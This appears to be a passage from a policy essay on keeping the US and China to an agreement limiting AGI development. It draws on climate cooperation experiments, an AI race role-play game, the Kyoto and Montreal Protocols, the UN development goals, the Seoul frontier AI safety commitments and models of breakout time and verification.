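In *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*, a commentary on the study, Jacquet (2013) sees some hope in the near miss, because the players were anonymous and could not punish or reward one another. In a follow-up, *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Hurlstone, Price and colleagues found that prompting people to think about their legacy weakened the effect of the delay.

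With the oak trees, the benefit came later and also went to strangers. The seven-week delay alone had a milder effect, which suggests that who benefited mattered at least as much as the wait, although seven weeks is short compared with several decades. Political leaders usually face both at once. A president who accepts a cap today slows the economy during his own term. If AGI is 20 years away, a later leader's voters get the safety benefit, but if it is two years away, he might benefit himself.

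However, the experiment matches only part of an AI race. Players who kept their money had it immediately, much as a government benefits this year from letting companies sell better chatbots. But the biggest prize, being first to AGI, is as far away as the danger. A leader who cares little about 2046 has as little reason to try to win then as to prevent a disaster then. Jacquet's result therefore applies best to limits that hurt ordinary AI business.

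### A game with no fixed end

Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) varied the deadline in a laboratory game that 41 groups of six students in Brussels played over several rounds (*Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*). Each player started with 40 units of play money and could give 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund each round. If the fund hadn't reached 120 units when the game ended, there was a 90 per cent chance that everyone in the group would lose what they had left.

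Twelve groups knew the game would last exactly ten rounds. For 14 groups, who faced mild uncertainty, it could end after any round from the eighth onwards, with a one in three chance each time. For the other 15, who faced strong uncertainty, it could end after any round from the sixth onwards, with a one in five chance each time. All the groups knew the game would last ten rounds on average. To be certain of reaching the target in time, a group needed to collect 12 units a round with a fixed end, 15 with mild uncertainty and 20 with strong uncertainty, out of a possible 24.

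Players who didn't know the end date gave more in the early rounds. About two thirds of the groups with a fixed deadline succeeded. Mild uncertainty left this rate almost unchanged, but strong uncertainty lowered it, as players were reluctant to give nearly the maximum from the start without knowing whether others would. Contributions also became less equal, with more players giving well over or well under half of their money. Each condition had about a dozen groups, so different outcomes in a few of them could have closed the gaps in success rates. In the researchers' simulations of the game, uncertainty hardly changed the success rate.

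In the successful groups with an uncertain end, players tended to give more after the others had given more, and less after the others had given less. In the groups with a fixed end, players mostly kept to their own plan. This roughly fits Fearon's theory, since punishing a cheat makes more sense when there may be more rounds to come. A fixed end also led to delay in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, a simulation of a similar game in which players who knew the deadline put off contributing for as long as they could.

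Having several rounds seems to help in itself. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013) uses a mathematical model to compare groups that could contribute over several rounds with groups that couldn't. The chance to respond to one another helped most when the risk of disaster was moderate, because at low risk nobody contributed and at high risk players were willing to contribute anyway.

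The main problem in applying these results to AGI is that contributions to a common fund accumulate, while restraint does not. Money that a player gave in the second round still counted in the ninth, but after a year in which both governments refrain from dangerous training, either could start the next day. Research on controlling AI and work on an inspection system do accumulate, so the experiment is more relevant to them than to a cap. The students also couldn't make their game end sooner, whereas a state that races may cause AGI to arrive earlier for everybody.

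### Playing out the race

A role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising comes much closer to the real situation. Teams of players represent the United States, China and large technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. Each turn, the teams secretly choose their policies and research, and a facilitator works out the consequences, sometimes by rolling dice. Research leads towards "radically transformative AI", which includes AGI. A team that builds it must roll dice to determine whether it is safe.

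*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 of these games, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had eight to 12 players. Three of the paper's four authors helped design the games and facilitated them.

Agreements to slow the race or build the AI together appeared in only a "few games" (the paper gives no number). After a treaty, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it would comply or secretly defect, and made defection harder if the teams had put effort into verification. Usually at least one team with a large research programme defected. It was more common for teams to race until the last stage and only then try to negotiate. These late talks usually failed to satisfy both states, and hurried agreements often broke down into cyberattacks or war in the closing minutes.

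The facilitators think teams had the best chances when they recognised the scale of the problem early, built trust over years and then signed treaties with strict verification. Pausing before AGI also led to better results. But no team that reached the final stage chose to delay deployment because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game. Some teams that took strong action on safety in the first turns later turned to other goals.

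These observations favour a long timeline, provided that governments use it, and are consistent with the fear that a short one would leave states trying to write a treaty in the final weeks. But the support is weak. The facilitators wrote up only 17 of the 43 games on the standard form, and otherwise relied on client reports and their memories. They didn't compare fast games with slow ones, so the lesson about early recognition is only an impression. The rule that invites teams to defect may have caused some of the cheating. An evening of play also can't reproduce years of diplomacy, and players risk little by betraying a treaty.

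The players weren't representative of government officials either. In 25 of the games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and all five conference games took place at events for effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI risk. Twenty-one games were in the United Kingdom, and none was in China. People this worried about AI should find it easier to agree than real officials would, which makes the rarity of agreements more striking. But Western players had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave. They usually portrayed those leaders as steady and careful about safety, which may reflect the players' own views more than how Beijing would act.

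Elections made long timelines less helpful in the game, which holds an American presidential election every two turns, or four years. The facilitators found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and existing agreements. Players portrayed the new president in very different ways, so this finding also depends on their guesses. If AGI is 20 years away, a treaty signed now would have to survive about five presidential elections, and a winner from either party could withdraw from it.

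## What the Kyoto Protocol shows about binding states that expect to lose by it

The United States and Canada each abandoned the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, after a change of government. A country that cut its emissions paid the full cost, while most of the benefit went to other countries and later generations, so many governments expected to lose by the treaty. Like a cap on AI training, it limited a valuable activity to prevent a shared danger. But states refused it for different reasons than they might refuse a cap on AI, so only some of its lessons apply.

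### How the Protocol worked

Under the Protocol, 38 industrialised countries, including Russia and much of Eastern Europe, accepted limits on six greenhouse gases for 2008 to 2012. The limits were meant to bring their combined emissions at least 5 per cent below the 1990 level. The United States agreed to cut emissions by 7 per cent and Japan and Canada by 6 per cent, while Russia could emit as much as it had in 1990 and Australia 8 per cent more. China, India and other developing countries had no limits, though negotiators hoped they would accept some in later rounds.

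Each country with a limit received an allowance for every tonne it could emit. A country that emitted less could sell its spare allowances, and one that emitted more could buy them or earn credits by paying for cuts in developing countries. The idea was to make cuts wherever they were cheapest.

The Protocol would take effect once 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced 55 per cent of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent and Russia for about 17, so the Protocol could take effect without either one but not without both. When the United States pulled out in 2001, Russia gained a veto. Russia ratified in November 2004, six months after the EU agreed terms for its entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the Protocol took effect in February 2005.

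Negotiators settled the penalties in 2001. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess, plus another 30 per cent of it, in the next period. It could also lose the right to sell allowances. Klaus Toepfer, then head of the UN Environment Programme, said that the new compliance system gave the treaty "teeth", according to IEMA's *Compliance body set up for Kyoto Protocol on reducing greenhouse gases* (2006).

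The economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that these penalties could not force countries to comply. Each country had to consent to its own limit for the next period, so a country that owed 130 tonnes could insist on a looser limit before it joined. It could also join, miss the target again and carry the debt forward indefinitely. The penalties also weren't legally binding, because making them so required an amendment that governments never adopted.

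Barrett also doubts that other countries would have used the trading ban against a big violator. Banning a large seller would raise permit prices for buyers, and banning a large buyer would lower them for sellers. The compliance committee suspended some countries, including Greece, Bulgaria and Ukraine, but for faulty emissions accounts, not for emitting too much.

He contrasts this with the WTO, which lets the injured party impose the punishment, whereas Kyoto relied on the violator to punish itself. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and WTO judges ruled that they broke the rules. The EU then prepared its own tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that President Bush needed to win in 2004. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European ones were due to start.

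### The states that left

Five months before the Kyoto conference, the U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 for *S. Res. 98* (1997), usually known as the Byrd-Hagel resolution. It had no legal force, but no treaty could get through the Senate against that many votes. The senators opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that bound rich countries without also setting new, scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period. They expected developing countries' emissions to overtake those of the United States and other rich countries as early as 2015.

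The Kyoto negotiators exempted the developing countries anyway. The Clinton administration signed the treaty in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001, President Bush wrote in his *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol* that he opposed the treaty because it "exempts 80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would damage the U.S. economy. The 80 percent figure is closer to the exempt countries' share of the world's population than to their share of emissions, since rich countries produced most emissions at the time.

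Canada ratified the protocol in 2002 and later withdrew. By 2005 its emissions were 25 per cent above the 1990 level, although its target was 6 per cent below it. If 1990 emissions count as 100 and Canada's had stayed at their 2005 level until 2012, it would have exceeded its limit by about 31 a year, or 157 over five years. The 30 per cent penalty would have raised the amount to be deducted from its next allowance to 203. If the next period had set the same limit, that deduction would have cut Canada's allowance from 94 a year to 53, less than half of what it was emitting.

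Canada could have bought allowances from other countries, which its environment minister, Peter Kent, said would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Instead, it announced in December 2011 that it was withdrawing from the protocol. The withdrawal took effect after a year's notice, 16 days before the commitment period ended, and Canada was never penalized.

Governments agreed only in December 2012 on an amendment setting a second period of limits, from 2013 to 2020. Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no new limits. The amendment needed three quarters of the parties to accept it, and it took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the day the second period ended.

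The United States therefore did not join, while Canada joined and later withdrew. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* treats staying in as a separate problem from joining and complying. It proposes that members pay into a common fund and get refunds in line with their emissions cuts, so that a country that leaves forfeits money it has already paid.

### What the treaty achieved

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found from the final emissions figures that all 36 countries that remained had complied. Only nine, including Japan, Spain and Norway, had emitted more than their limits and needed to use allowances or credits from elsewhere. Their combined excess was about 1 per cent of the emissions the treaty covered.

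The group as a whole emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than it was allowed to. But 2.2 billion tonnes of this was "hot air", the critics' term for the spare allowances of former communist countries whose industry had collapsed after 1990. Russia and Ukraine didn't have to do anything to comply, because their limits were set at the 1990 level and by 2005 their emissions were already 29 and 55 per cent below it.

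Shishlov and colleagues estimate that the surplus would have been about 1 billion tonnes a year smaller if the United States and Canada had taken part. They stress that neither adding these two countries nor removing the hot air would on its own have put the group over its limit. Doing both probably would have, leaving a shortfall of roughly 0.8 billion tonnes a year if the estimates can simply be added.

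Some emissions also moved abroad. In *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) compared what countries emitted at home with their carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making the goods they import. Countries with Kyoto limits cut their domestic emissions by about 7 per cent, but their footprints didn't shrink, and the ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. In a related paper, Aichele and Felbermayr found that the carbon in goods these countries bought from countries without limits rose by around 8 per cent. They conclude that the Protocol had at best no effect on the world's emissions.

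This conclusion is less certain than the compliance figures. Countries that accept climate limits differ from those that don't, so Aichele and Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court to isolate Kyoto's effect. That works only if court membership is connected with a country's carbon trade solely through Kyoto. China's export boom after it joined the WTO in 2001 also makes the effect harder to isolate. Still, Kyoto may have done nothing for the climate even though every remaining member complied.

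### Why joining has to pay

Before Kyoto's limits applied, Barrett, who co-designed the poker-chip experiment on uncertain thresholds, had developed a theory that explains this result. No outside authority can enforce a treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no state gains by staying out and no member gains by breaking the rules.

He treats getting states to join as a harder problem than getting them to comply. The worst a member can do to the others is to behave as if it had left, so a threat strong enough to stop states from leaving will also stop them from cheating. But the other members have to be willing to carry out the threat, and if their only way to punish a state is to stop cutting their own emissions, they hurt themselves too.

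Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, models this with identical countries. Suppose a cut costs the country that makes it 10 and is worth 4 to every country, including that one. No country will cut alone, because it would pay 10 to get 4. If ten countries all cut, each pays 10 and gets 40, for a net gain of 30.

Now suppose one of the ten leaves. The other nine are each still 26 better off if they carry on and get nothing if they stop in protest, so they carry on, and the country that left gets 36 for free. Others leave for the same reason until only three remain, each 2 better off. If one of those three left, the other two would each get 8 at a cost of 10, so they would stop. Because their threat to stop is believable, all three stay.

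The table repeats these calculations for ten countries when cuts are worth less. The numbers illustrate Barrett's model but don't come from his paper.

| What one country's cut is worth to each country | Countries that stay in | Total gain if all ten cut | Total gain under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 300 | 90 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 50 | 35 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All ten countries stay in only when there is very little to gain. Barrett proves a general version of this result and concludes that a treaty can keep all of the world's 200 or so countries only when the total gains are small. Deep cuts and wide membership therefore tend to conflict. Unlike those in the model, real countries differ in size and can cut by any amount, and Barrett says his model doesn't cover agreements that fall short of full cooperation.

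The theory also helps explain why states comply with most treaties. The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes attribute this to an international norm of keeping promises, while the political scientist George Downs and his colleagues think states mostly avoid agreements that would require much of them. Kyoto fits the second explanation better, since so many members had generous limits. Barrett finds that it hardly matters which explanation is right, because a norm of obeying treaties doesn't oblige any state to join one.

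When the United States withdrew, Canada and Japan made their own ratification conditional on more generous credit for the carbon that forests absorb. They got the credit, which reduced the emissions cuts they had to make, and both ratified. Europe had already failed to draw others into deeper cuts. In 1992, European officials proposed a carbon tax on the condition that other rich countries adopt one too, and dropped it when the others refused. Before Kyoto, they offered to cut emissions by 15 per cent if other rich countries did the same, and ended up with a target of 8 per cent.

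Barrett (2002), in *Towards a Better Climate Treaty*, blames the order of the Kyoto negotiations. Governments first agreed on targets, then on ways to meet them cheaply, and only later considered whether countries had a reason to join or comply. He thinks they should have begun with the last question.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It began with 24 countries, and eventually every member of the UN joined. Developed countries stopped making CFCs by about 1995, and the rest of the world by 2010. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and a study that Barrett cites found that by 2007 the treaty had already cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto was meant to.

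The Montreal Protocol relied mainly on a ban on trade between members and non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and products containing them. A country that stayed out would lose most of its market, and staying out became more costly as more countries joined. The threat was credible because members would have wanted the ban anyway, to stop factories from moving to countries without limits. Barrett writes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that when Russia looked likely to break the rules, an implied threat to restrict its trade was enough.

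Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries had to reach the same end point as rich ones, but they had more time. From 1990 they also had their costs paid by a fund, to which rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. The extra time and money helped persuade developing countries to accept the limits. They also made the treaty fairer, because it is hard to justify punishing a poor country for refusing a burden it can't afford.

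Ozone depletion was also an easier problem to solve. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists the availability of reasonable substitutes, the simple link to skin cancer, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. The companies that made CFCs were also in the best position to sell the replacements. Barrett doubts that climate negotiators could copy the trade ban, because nearly all goods cause some emissions and working out how much each product caused is almost impossible.

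### Climate change and the AI race

When a country cuts its emissions, every country benefits, and no country gains power over the others by emitting first. But a state that holds back from AI research might give its rival a permanent advantage. *Why AGI is not like climate change*, a blog post by act65 (2025), ranks the outcomes of both problems from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). In the long run, a stable climate ranks 4 for each country and for humanity. Mutual restraint on AGI ranks 4 for humanity but only 3 for each racing state, because each still sees racing alone as a 4.

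act65 argues that climate change turns from a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma as the damage mounts, and that AGI has no similar process. A country that overfishes eventually empties the sea, but an AI lead doesn't run out, rivals can't easily see each other's mistakes, and there may be only one round. The comparison is too kind to climate diplomacy. The first global target that anyone proposed, at a conference in Toronto in 1988, was a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but by 2004 emissions had risen 32 per cent. It may also be too gloomy about AI, as act65 partly concedes, because the 4 disappears if a state that races is likely to lose control of what it builds.

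A cap on AI training would at first need only two states, which makes agreement easier than if it needed dozens, as Kyoto did. In Barrett's model, two countries that care enough about the future can always sustain full cooperation, while three or more may fail to. As AGI becomes cheaper to build, more states would have to join.

A threat to retaliate is also more believable in an AI race than it was under Kyoto. Nine of the ten countries in the example kept cutting emissions after the tenth left, roughly as Kyoto's members did after 2001. A state that found its rival racing to build AI would have strong reason to race too, but this also means that the agreement would fail if even one state refused. And the threat works only if there is time to carry it out, which is doubtful if AGI is a year or two away.

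Exempting a rival would cause the same trouble as it did in 1997. Trump's complaint in November 2026 that China has no guardrails closely resembles Bush's complaint about Kyoto. The Byrd-Hagel resolution, though, didn't require China to make the same cuts as the United States, only to accept some commitment on the same schedule. An AI agreement with different limits for the leader and the follower could meet that test if both sets of limits started together. A cap on training would find it much harder to pass the senators' other test, which was to avoid serious harm to the economy. Trump has raised a similar objection to rules that destroy trillions of dollars of value.

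AI training could also move abroad, as factories did under Kyoto. A cap on training inside two countries would give companies from both a reason to rent chips elsewhere, as Chinese companies have already done. The Montreal negotiators dealt with the problem of relocation by limiting what each country consumed as well as what it produced. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a limit that applied to a company wherever it trained its models.

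The Montreal Protocol's other methods suit AI less well. Cutting non-members off from advanced chips would hurt them, but the United States already restricts chip sales to China without a treaty, so it would have to offer to lift those controls if China joined. A fund could compensate China for lost business, but not for giving up its hope of building AGI first. CFC makers had another product to sell, while no one has found a substitute for the military advantage that governments expect from AGI. Safer and narrower AI systems might replace much of AGI's commercial value, which could make companies more willing than armies to accept limits.

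Kyoto's weak penalties would deter even less in an AI race. If an AI treaty punished violators by making them train less in the next period, they could bargain over that period's cap, as Barrett feared. A state that had already built AGI might not care about the next period. To deter violations, a penalty would have to take effect before the violator benefited, and someone else would have to impose it.

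Withdrawal is an even bigger danger. Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol did little harm to the climate because Canada produced about 2 per cent of the world's emissions. If the United States or China gave a year's notice that it was leaving a cap on AI training, the other would have to start racing at once, and the agreement would collapse long before the year was up.

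## What the UN development goals show about promises without penalties

Kyoto's penalties were too weak to hold anyone to the treaty, and the UN development goals have no penalties. Since 2000, governments have adopted public targets for reducing poverty, disease and hunger, measured progress with shared indicators and reported the results. A government that misses a target risks little more than embarrassment. Summit declarations and company pledges on AI work in much the same way, so the record of the development goals gives some idea of what such promises can achieve.

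### How the goals work

In September 2000 the leaders of 189 countries adopted the Millennium Declaration, which UN officials turned into eight Millennium Development Goals (MDGs). Friedman notes in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals* that countries were to measure progress from 1990 to 2015. One target was to cut the death rate of children under five by two thirds. Starting from 1990 let governments count ten years of progress made before the declaration.

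The eighth goal, on aid, trade and debt, asked the most of rich countries. *Change of Pace* (McArthur and Rasmussen, 2017) points out that its targets had no numerical benchmarks, so rich countries had only vague targets for the help they gave, even though poor countries had precise targets for results.

In 2015 all 193 UN members adopted the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), a set of 17 goals and 169 targets that apply to rich and poor countries alike. Most of the targets are due by 2030. The General Assembly adopted shared indicators for measuring progress only on 6 July 2017, nearly two years later, according to the United Nations (2026). Governments present voluntary national reviews of their own progress at a forum in New York each July, and Lafortune and Sachs count 190 countries that have done so. Nobody can order a government to submit a review or punish it for submitting a flattering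 one.

The United Nations' *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026) gives the latest official figures for the 139 targets with enough data to show a trend. About 36 per cent are on track or making moderate progress, 49 per cent are moving too slowly, and 15 per cent are worse than in 2015. Xinhua's *UN report shows uneven, insufficient progress on SDGs* (2026) described the whole first group as "on track", which overstates the progress. The UN Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a research network that supports the goals, projects that countries will meet only 16 per cent of the targets by 2030, according to the Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress, global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026).

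### The American rejection

President Obama committed the United States to the SDGs in 2015, but the country never presented a national review. In March 2025, under the Trump administration, the American diplomat Edward Heartney told the General Assembly that his country "rejects and denounces" the goals (Besheer, 2025, *At UN, Trump's domestic policies enter international arena*). AP's *In 2015, Obama committed the US to achieving UN global goals* described this as one of the first renunciations by any country, possibly the first.

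The United States objected to a resolution on an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence because it reaffirmed the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). The resolution passed by 162 votes to 3, with only Argentina and Israel joining the United States in opposition. The United Nations' *General Assembly Holds 58th Plenary Meeting* records the US position that the resolution promoted "soft global governance" at odds with US sovereignty. The United States' *Explanation of vote* shows that later that year, in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the country dissociated itself from wording in 16 resolutions because of references to the SDGs, gender or a recent UN pact.

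Loose terms usually persuade states to join an agreement, and every UN member accepted the SDGs for almost ten years. But a government that objects to international rules on principle may reject even an unenforceable promise. Trump's refusal of "any form of globalist regulation" of AI is the same kind of objection, so weakening an AI agreement might not overcome it.

The other countries didn't follow the United States out of the development goals, and they could carry on without it. A cap on AI training would be harder to sustain if the United States left. But money for the goals has become scarcer, with aid from rich countries falling by a record 23 per cent in 2025, the year the United States closed its main aid agency.

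### Whether progress sped up after 2000

McArthur and Rasmussen worked out how quickly developing countries were improving before the MDGs, mostly during the 1990s, and projected that pace forward to 2015. They then compared the projection with what happened:

| Measure | Difference from the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Deaths of children under five | 8.8 to 17.3 million fewer |
| Deaths from HIV/AIDS | 8.7 million fewer |
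| Deaths from tuberculosis | 3.1 million fewer |
| Deaths of mothers | 0.4 to 0.6 million fewer |
| People who had finished primary school | 111 million more |
| People in extreme poverty (by 2013) | 471 million fewer |
| People with basic sanitation | 19 million more |
| People with improved drinking water | 99 million fewer |
| Undernourished people | 169 million more |

McArthur and Rasmussen find that China and India account for only about a fifth of the lives saved, and sub-Saharan Africa for about two thirds. This is evidence against the claim of some sceptics that most of the gains came from China and India, which would have grown anyway. In African and low-income countries, the average yearly rate of decline in child mortality rose by more than two percentage points. Results were worst for the environment, and developing countries lost more than 700,000 square kilometres of forest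 between 2000 and 2015.

The developing world as a whole still missed the child mortality target. Its child death rate fell from 100 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 47 in 2015, but the target was a two-thirds cut, to about 33.

### What would have happened anyway

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the goals, so it is hard to know how much of these gains to credit to them. Extending the earlier trend gives an estimate, but the estimate depends on which trend is chosen. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 children in a country died before the age of five in 2000, and the rate then fell by 5 per cent a year, reaching 46 in 2015. If the rate had been falling by 2 per cent a year before 2000, it would have reached 74 on the old trend, so the faster progress spared 28 children in every 1,000. If it had been falling by 3 per cent, it would have reached 63, and the faster progress spared only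 17.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal, because progress was unusually slow in the early 1990s. Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era* gives McArthur and Rasmussen's revised estimates, based on newer data. Faster progress saved 18.7 million children when measured against the whole of the 1990s, but 9.7 million when measured against 1996 to 2001. The revision also changed the estimate of extra primary school pupils from 111 million to at least 74 million.

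A better trend line still wouldn't show what caused the change. Nearly every country adopted the MDGs, so there is no group of similar countries without them to compare against. Economic growth and cheaper medicines could have produced much of the improvement. McArthur and Rasmussen say they don't test causation. McArthur discloses that he managed the UN Millennium Project, which advised on how to achieve the goals, though he and Rasmussen aimed for an independent analysis.

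Friedman looked for the date when each trend changed. According to McArthur and Rasmussen, he tested 19 indicators and found a positive change after 2000 only in debt relief. They object that he would count a turning point in 1995 as evidence against the MDGs even if progress then stayed twice as fast as before. They add that steady progress might also be a success if the goals prevented a slowdown. This is possible, but the goals are very hard to fault if unchanged progress doesn't count against them.

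Conclusions about progress against HIV depend on what researchers measure. Friedman used the share of people infected and dated the turning point to 1997. McArthur and Rasmussen counted deaths, because treatment keeps infected people alive without curing them. The Global Fund, an international body that pays for treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, made its first grants in 2003, and the United States launched a large AIDS programme the same year. Deaths then fell far below the earlier trend.

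Sanitation and hunger had targets too, but progress on them was much less impressive, so having a target can't explain why health did so well. McArthur and Rasmussen point to the new institutions, private donations and public money that health attracted, and ask whether anyone had similar responsibility for sanitation or hunger. The MDGs may have helped to attract the health money, but nobody has measured how much of it would have come without them.

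The United Nations (2026) is more confident, calling the evidence "unambiguous" that sustained global commitment produces measurable change. Its examples include the rise in internet access from 40 to 74 per cent of the world's population since 2015. Phone companies would surely have connected many of those people without a UN target.

### What governments did differently

Researchers had published more than 3,000 studies of the SDGs by April 2021, and together these suggest that the goals have mostly changed how people talk. Ministers cite the SDGs in speeches and plans, and some governments have set up offices to coordinate work on them. There is little sign that governments have moved much money or passed stricter laws because of them.

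Governments also tend to emphasise the goals that fit their existing policies. Paraguay wrote its 2030 development plan in 2014, a year before the SDGs were adopted, and never merged it with them. South Africa adopted an energy plan in 2019 under which coal would still supply 59 per cent of its electricity in 2030. The goals have had larger effects in some cities, and campaigners in several countries have used them to hold officials to their promises.

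This research covers only the early years of the SDGs and relies heavily on English-language journals. Many of the studies also assume that any change in line with the goals after 2015 happened because of them. That assumption would tend to overstate the goals' influence, so the finding that their influence was modest is more believable.

### Promises between rivals

Child mortality is a poor model for an AI race, because a state doesn't lose power when a rival's children survive. If Kenya vaccinates more children and Tanzania doesn't, Kenya is still better off. A government that pursues a health target alone gets most of the benefit, whereas a state that holds back alone in the prisoner's dilemma gets the worst payoff. Li Junhua, the UN's head of economic and social affairs, made the same point when he called sustainable development "a shared endeavor, not a zero-sum game", according to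 Xinhua. The record of the goals is therefore weak evidence of whether the United States or China would keep a promise to slow down.

The SDGs are more useful as an example of the groundwork for an agreement. When they began, data were missing for half of the indicators, and the UN now has figures for nearly all of them. Washington and Beijing could begin the same way, by agreeing on the definitions they still lack. But agreeing on the SDG indicators took nearly two years and collecting the data took far longer, which is a long time for a government that expects AGI in two years.

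Publishing the figures is also riskier in a race. Learning a neighbour's child mortality rate doesn't tempt a country to be reckless, but in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams that see a close rival's capability may cut safety to get ahead. Two governments could more safely share accident counts, or the proportion of models that outsiders had tested, than rankings of what their best systems can do.

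The SDGs' distant deadline also let leaders take credit for a promise and leave the work of keeping it to their successors, much as players in the climate game gave less when strangers would benefit decades later. Obama accepted targets for 2030 and left office almost 14 years before the deadline, so he would never have to answer for missing them. With four years left, Amina Mohammed, the UN's deputy secretary-general, was asking for "a decisive final push". War, debt and falling aid have also slowed progress. Mohammed said that many countries had to deliver on promises "without the tools to keep them", according to allAfrica's *'Shared Blueprint for Peace'* (2026). A promise to limit AI by 2040 would let leaders delay in the same way, and AGI might arrive before anyone had to act on it.

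### The Seoul commitments

The closest AI equivalent is a set of promises made by companies. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining how it tested for severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if its safeguards couldn't keep the risk below that level.

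That last promise is stronger than anything the US or Chinese government has offered. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so the commitments lack shared indicators like those of the SDGs, and companies face no penalty for breaking them.

About a dozen of the 20 companies had published a framework by the spring of 2025. Zhipu and the French company Mistral were among those that missed the deadline. The deadline doesn't account for all of the published frameworks, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit. It probably did prompt Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which published theirs in the week or so before the Paris summit. A deadline nine months away was close enough to get companies to publish documents.

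Companies have been less reliable about fulfilling the substance of their commitments. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft safety framework in February 2025, promised a revised version within three months and took six. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model and published a safety summary about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The dispute ended there because there was no agreed test of compliance and no independent body to rule on it.

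California made part of the promise compulsory in September 2025. Large developers must now publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The voluntary frameworks made this easier because legislators could require something the biggest companies already had. A common limit on risk would have been harder to require, since the companies had never agreed on one.

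A promise to stop developing AI is the hardest kind to keep. Health ministries don't reserve the right to vaccinate fewer children if a neighboring country does, but Brundage found escape clauses in AI companies' safety policies. The companies have an obvious reason for these clauses, because a developer that stops alone may lose its customers and do little to reduce the danger. But if each company may relax its safeguards when another does, one careless developer can release all of them from their promises.

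## What could hold states to an AI agreement

Governments that signed an AI treaty would have the same reason as AI companies to want an escape clause. A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that prevents a party from breaking a promise or leaves it worse off for doing so. In an AI race, a good one would reveal a breach before the cheater profited from it and leave the cheater worse off than if it had complied. The leading state would join only if the agreement left it no worse off than staying out.

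### Breakout time and detection time

Breakout time is how long a cheater needs to gain a decisive lead. Suppose a follower that cheats in secret needs 12 months to overtake a leader that has stopped. If inspectors take six months to notice and the leader takes another three to restart its programme, the leader restarts while still ahead. If the follower needs only eight months, it overtakes the leader a month before the leader restarts.

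*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) argues that a pause shortens breakout time, the time a follower that cheats would need to catch a leader that has halted. In Gan's example, a follower that starts six months behind would at first need 12 months, because about four fifths of its progress came from the leader's ideas, which help it less as the gap closes. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months. After a year in which nobody cheats, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7.

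Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every cheat. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for cheating without a response and 1 for an open race. If inspectors have a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, the average payoff from cheating is about 2.5, the same as from complying. But a government that cheats anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

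Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from cooperating. As breakout time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster, which costs more. In Gan's example, the cost outgrows the gain after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the two countries would never sign.

Gan made up the payoffs and took much of the rest from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the dates mean little. He also counts the follower as successful once it passes the leader's frozen level, although in his simulation a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the most advanced AI first. The underlying problem doesn't depend on those choices, because as long as chips pile up during a pause, a cheater can move faster in the third year than in the first.

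### Counting chips and checking what they do

Most verification proposals focus on chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to check, partly because nobody can build a frontier model without it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into tracking new chips, checking what known chips are doing, and finding hidden ones.

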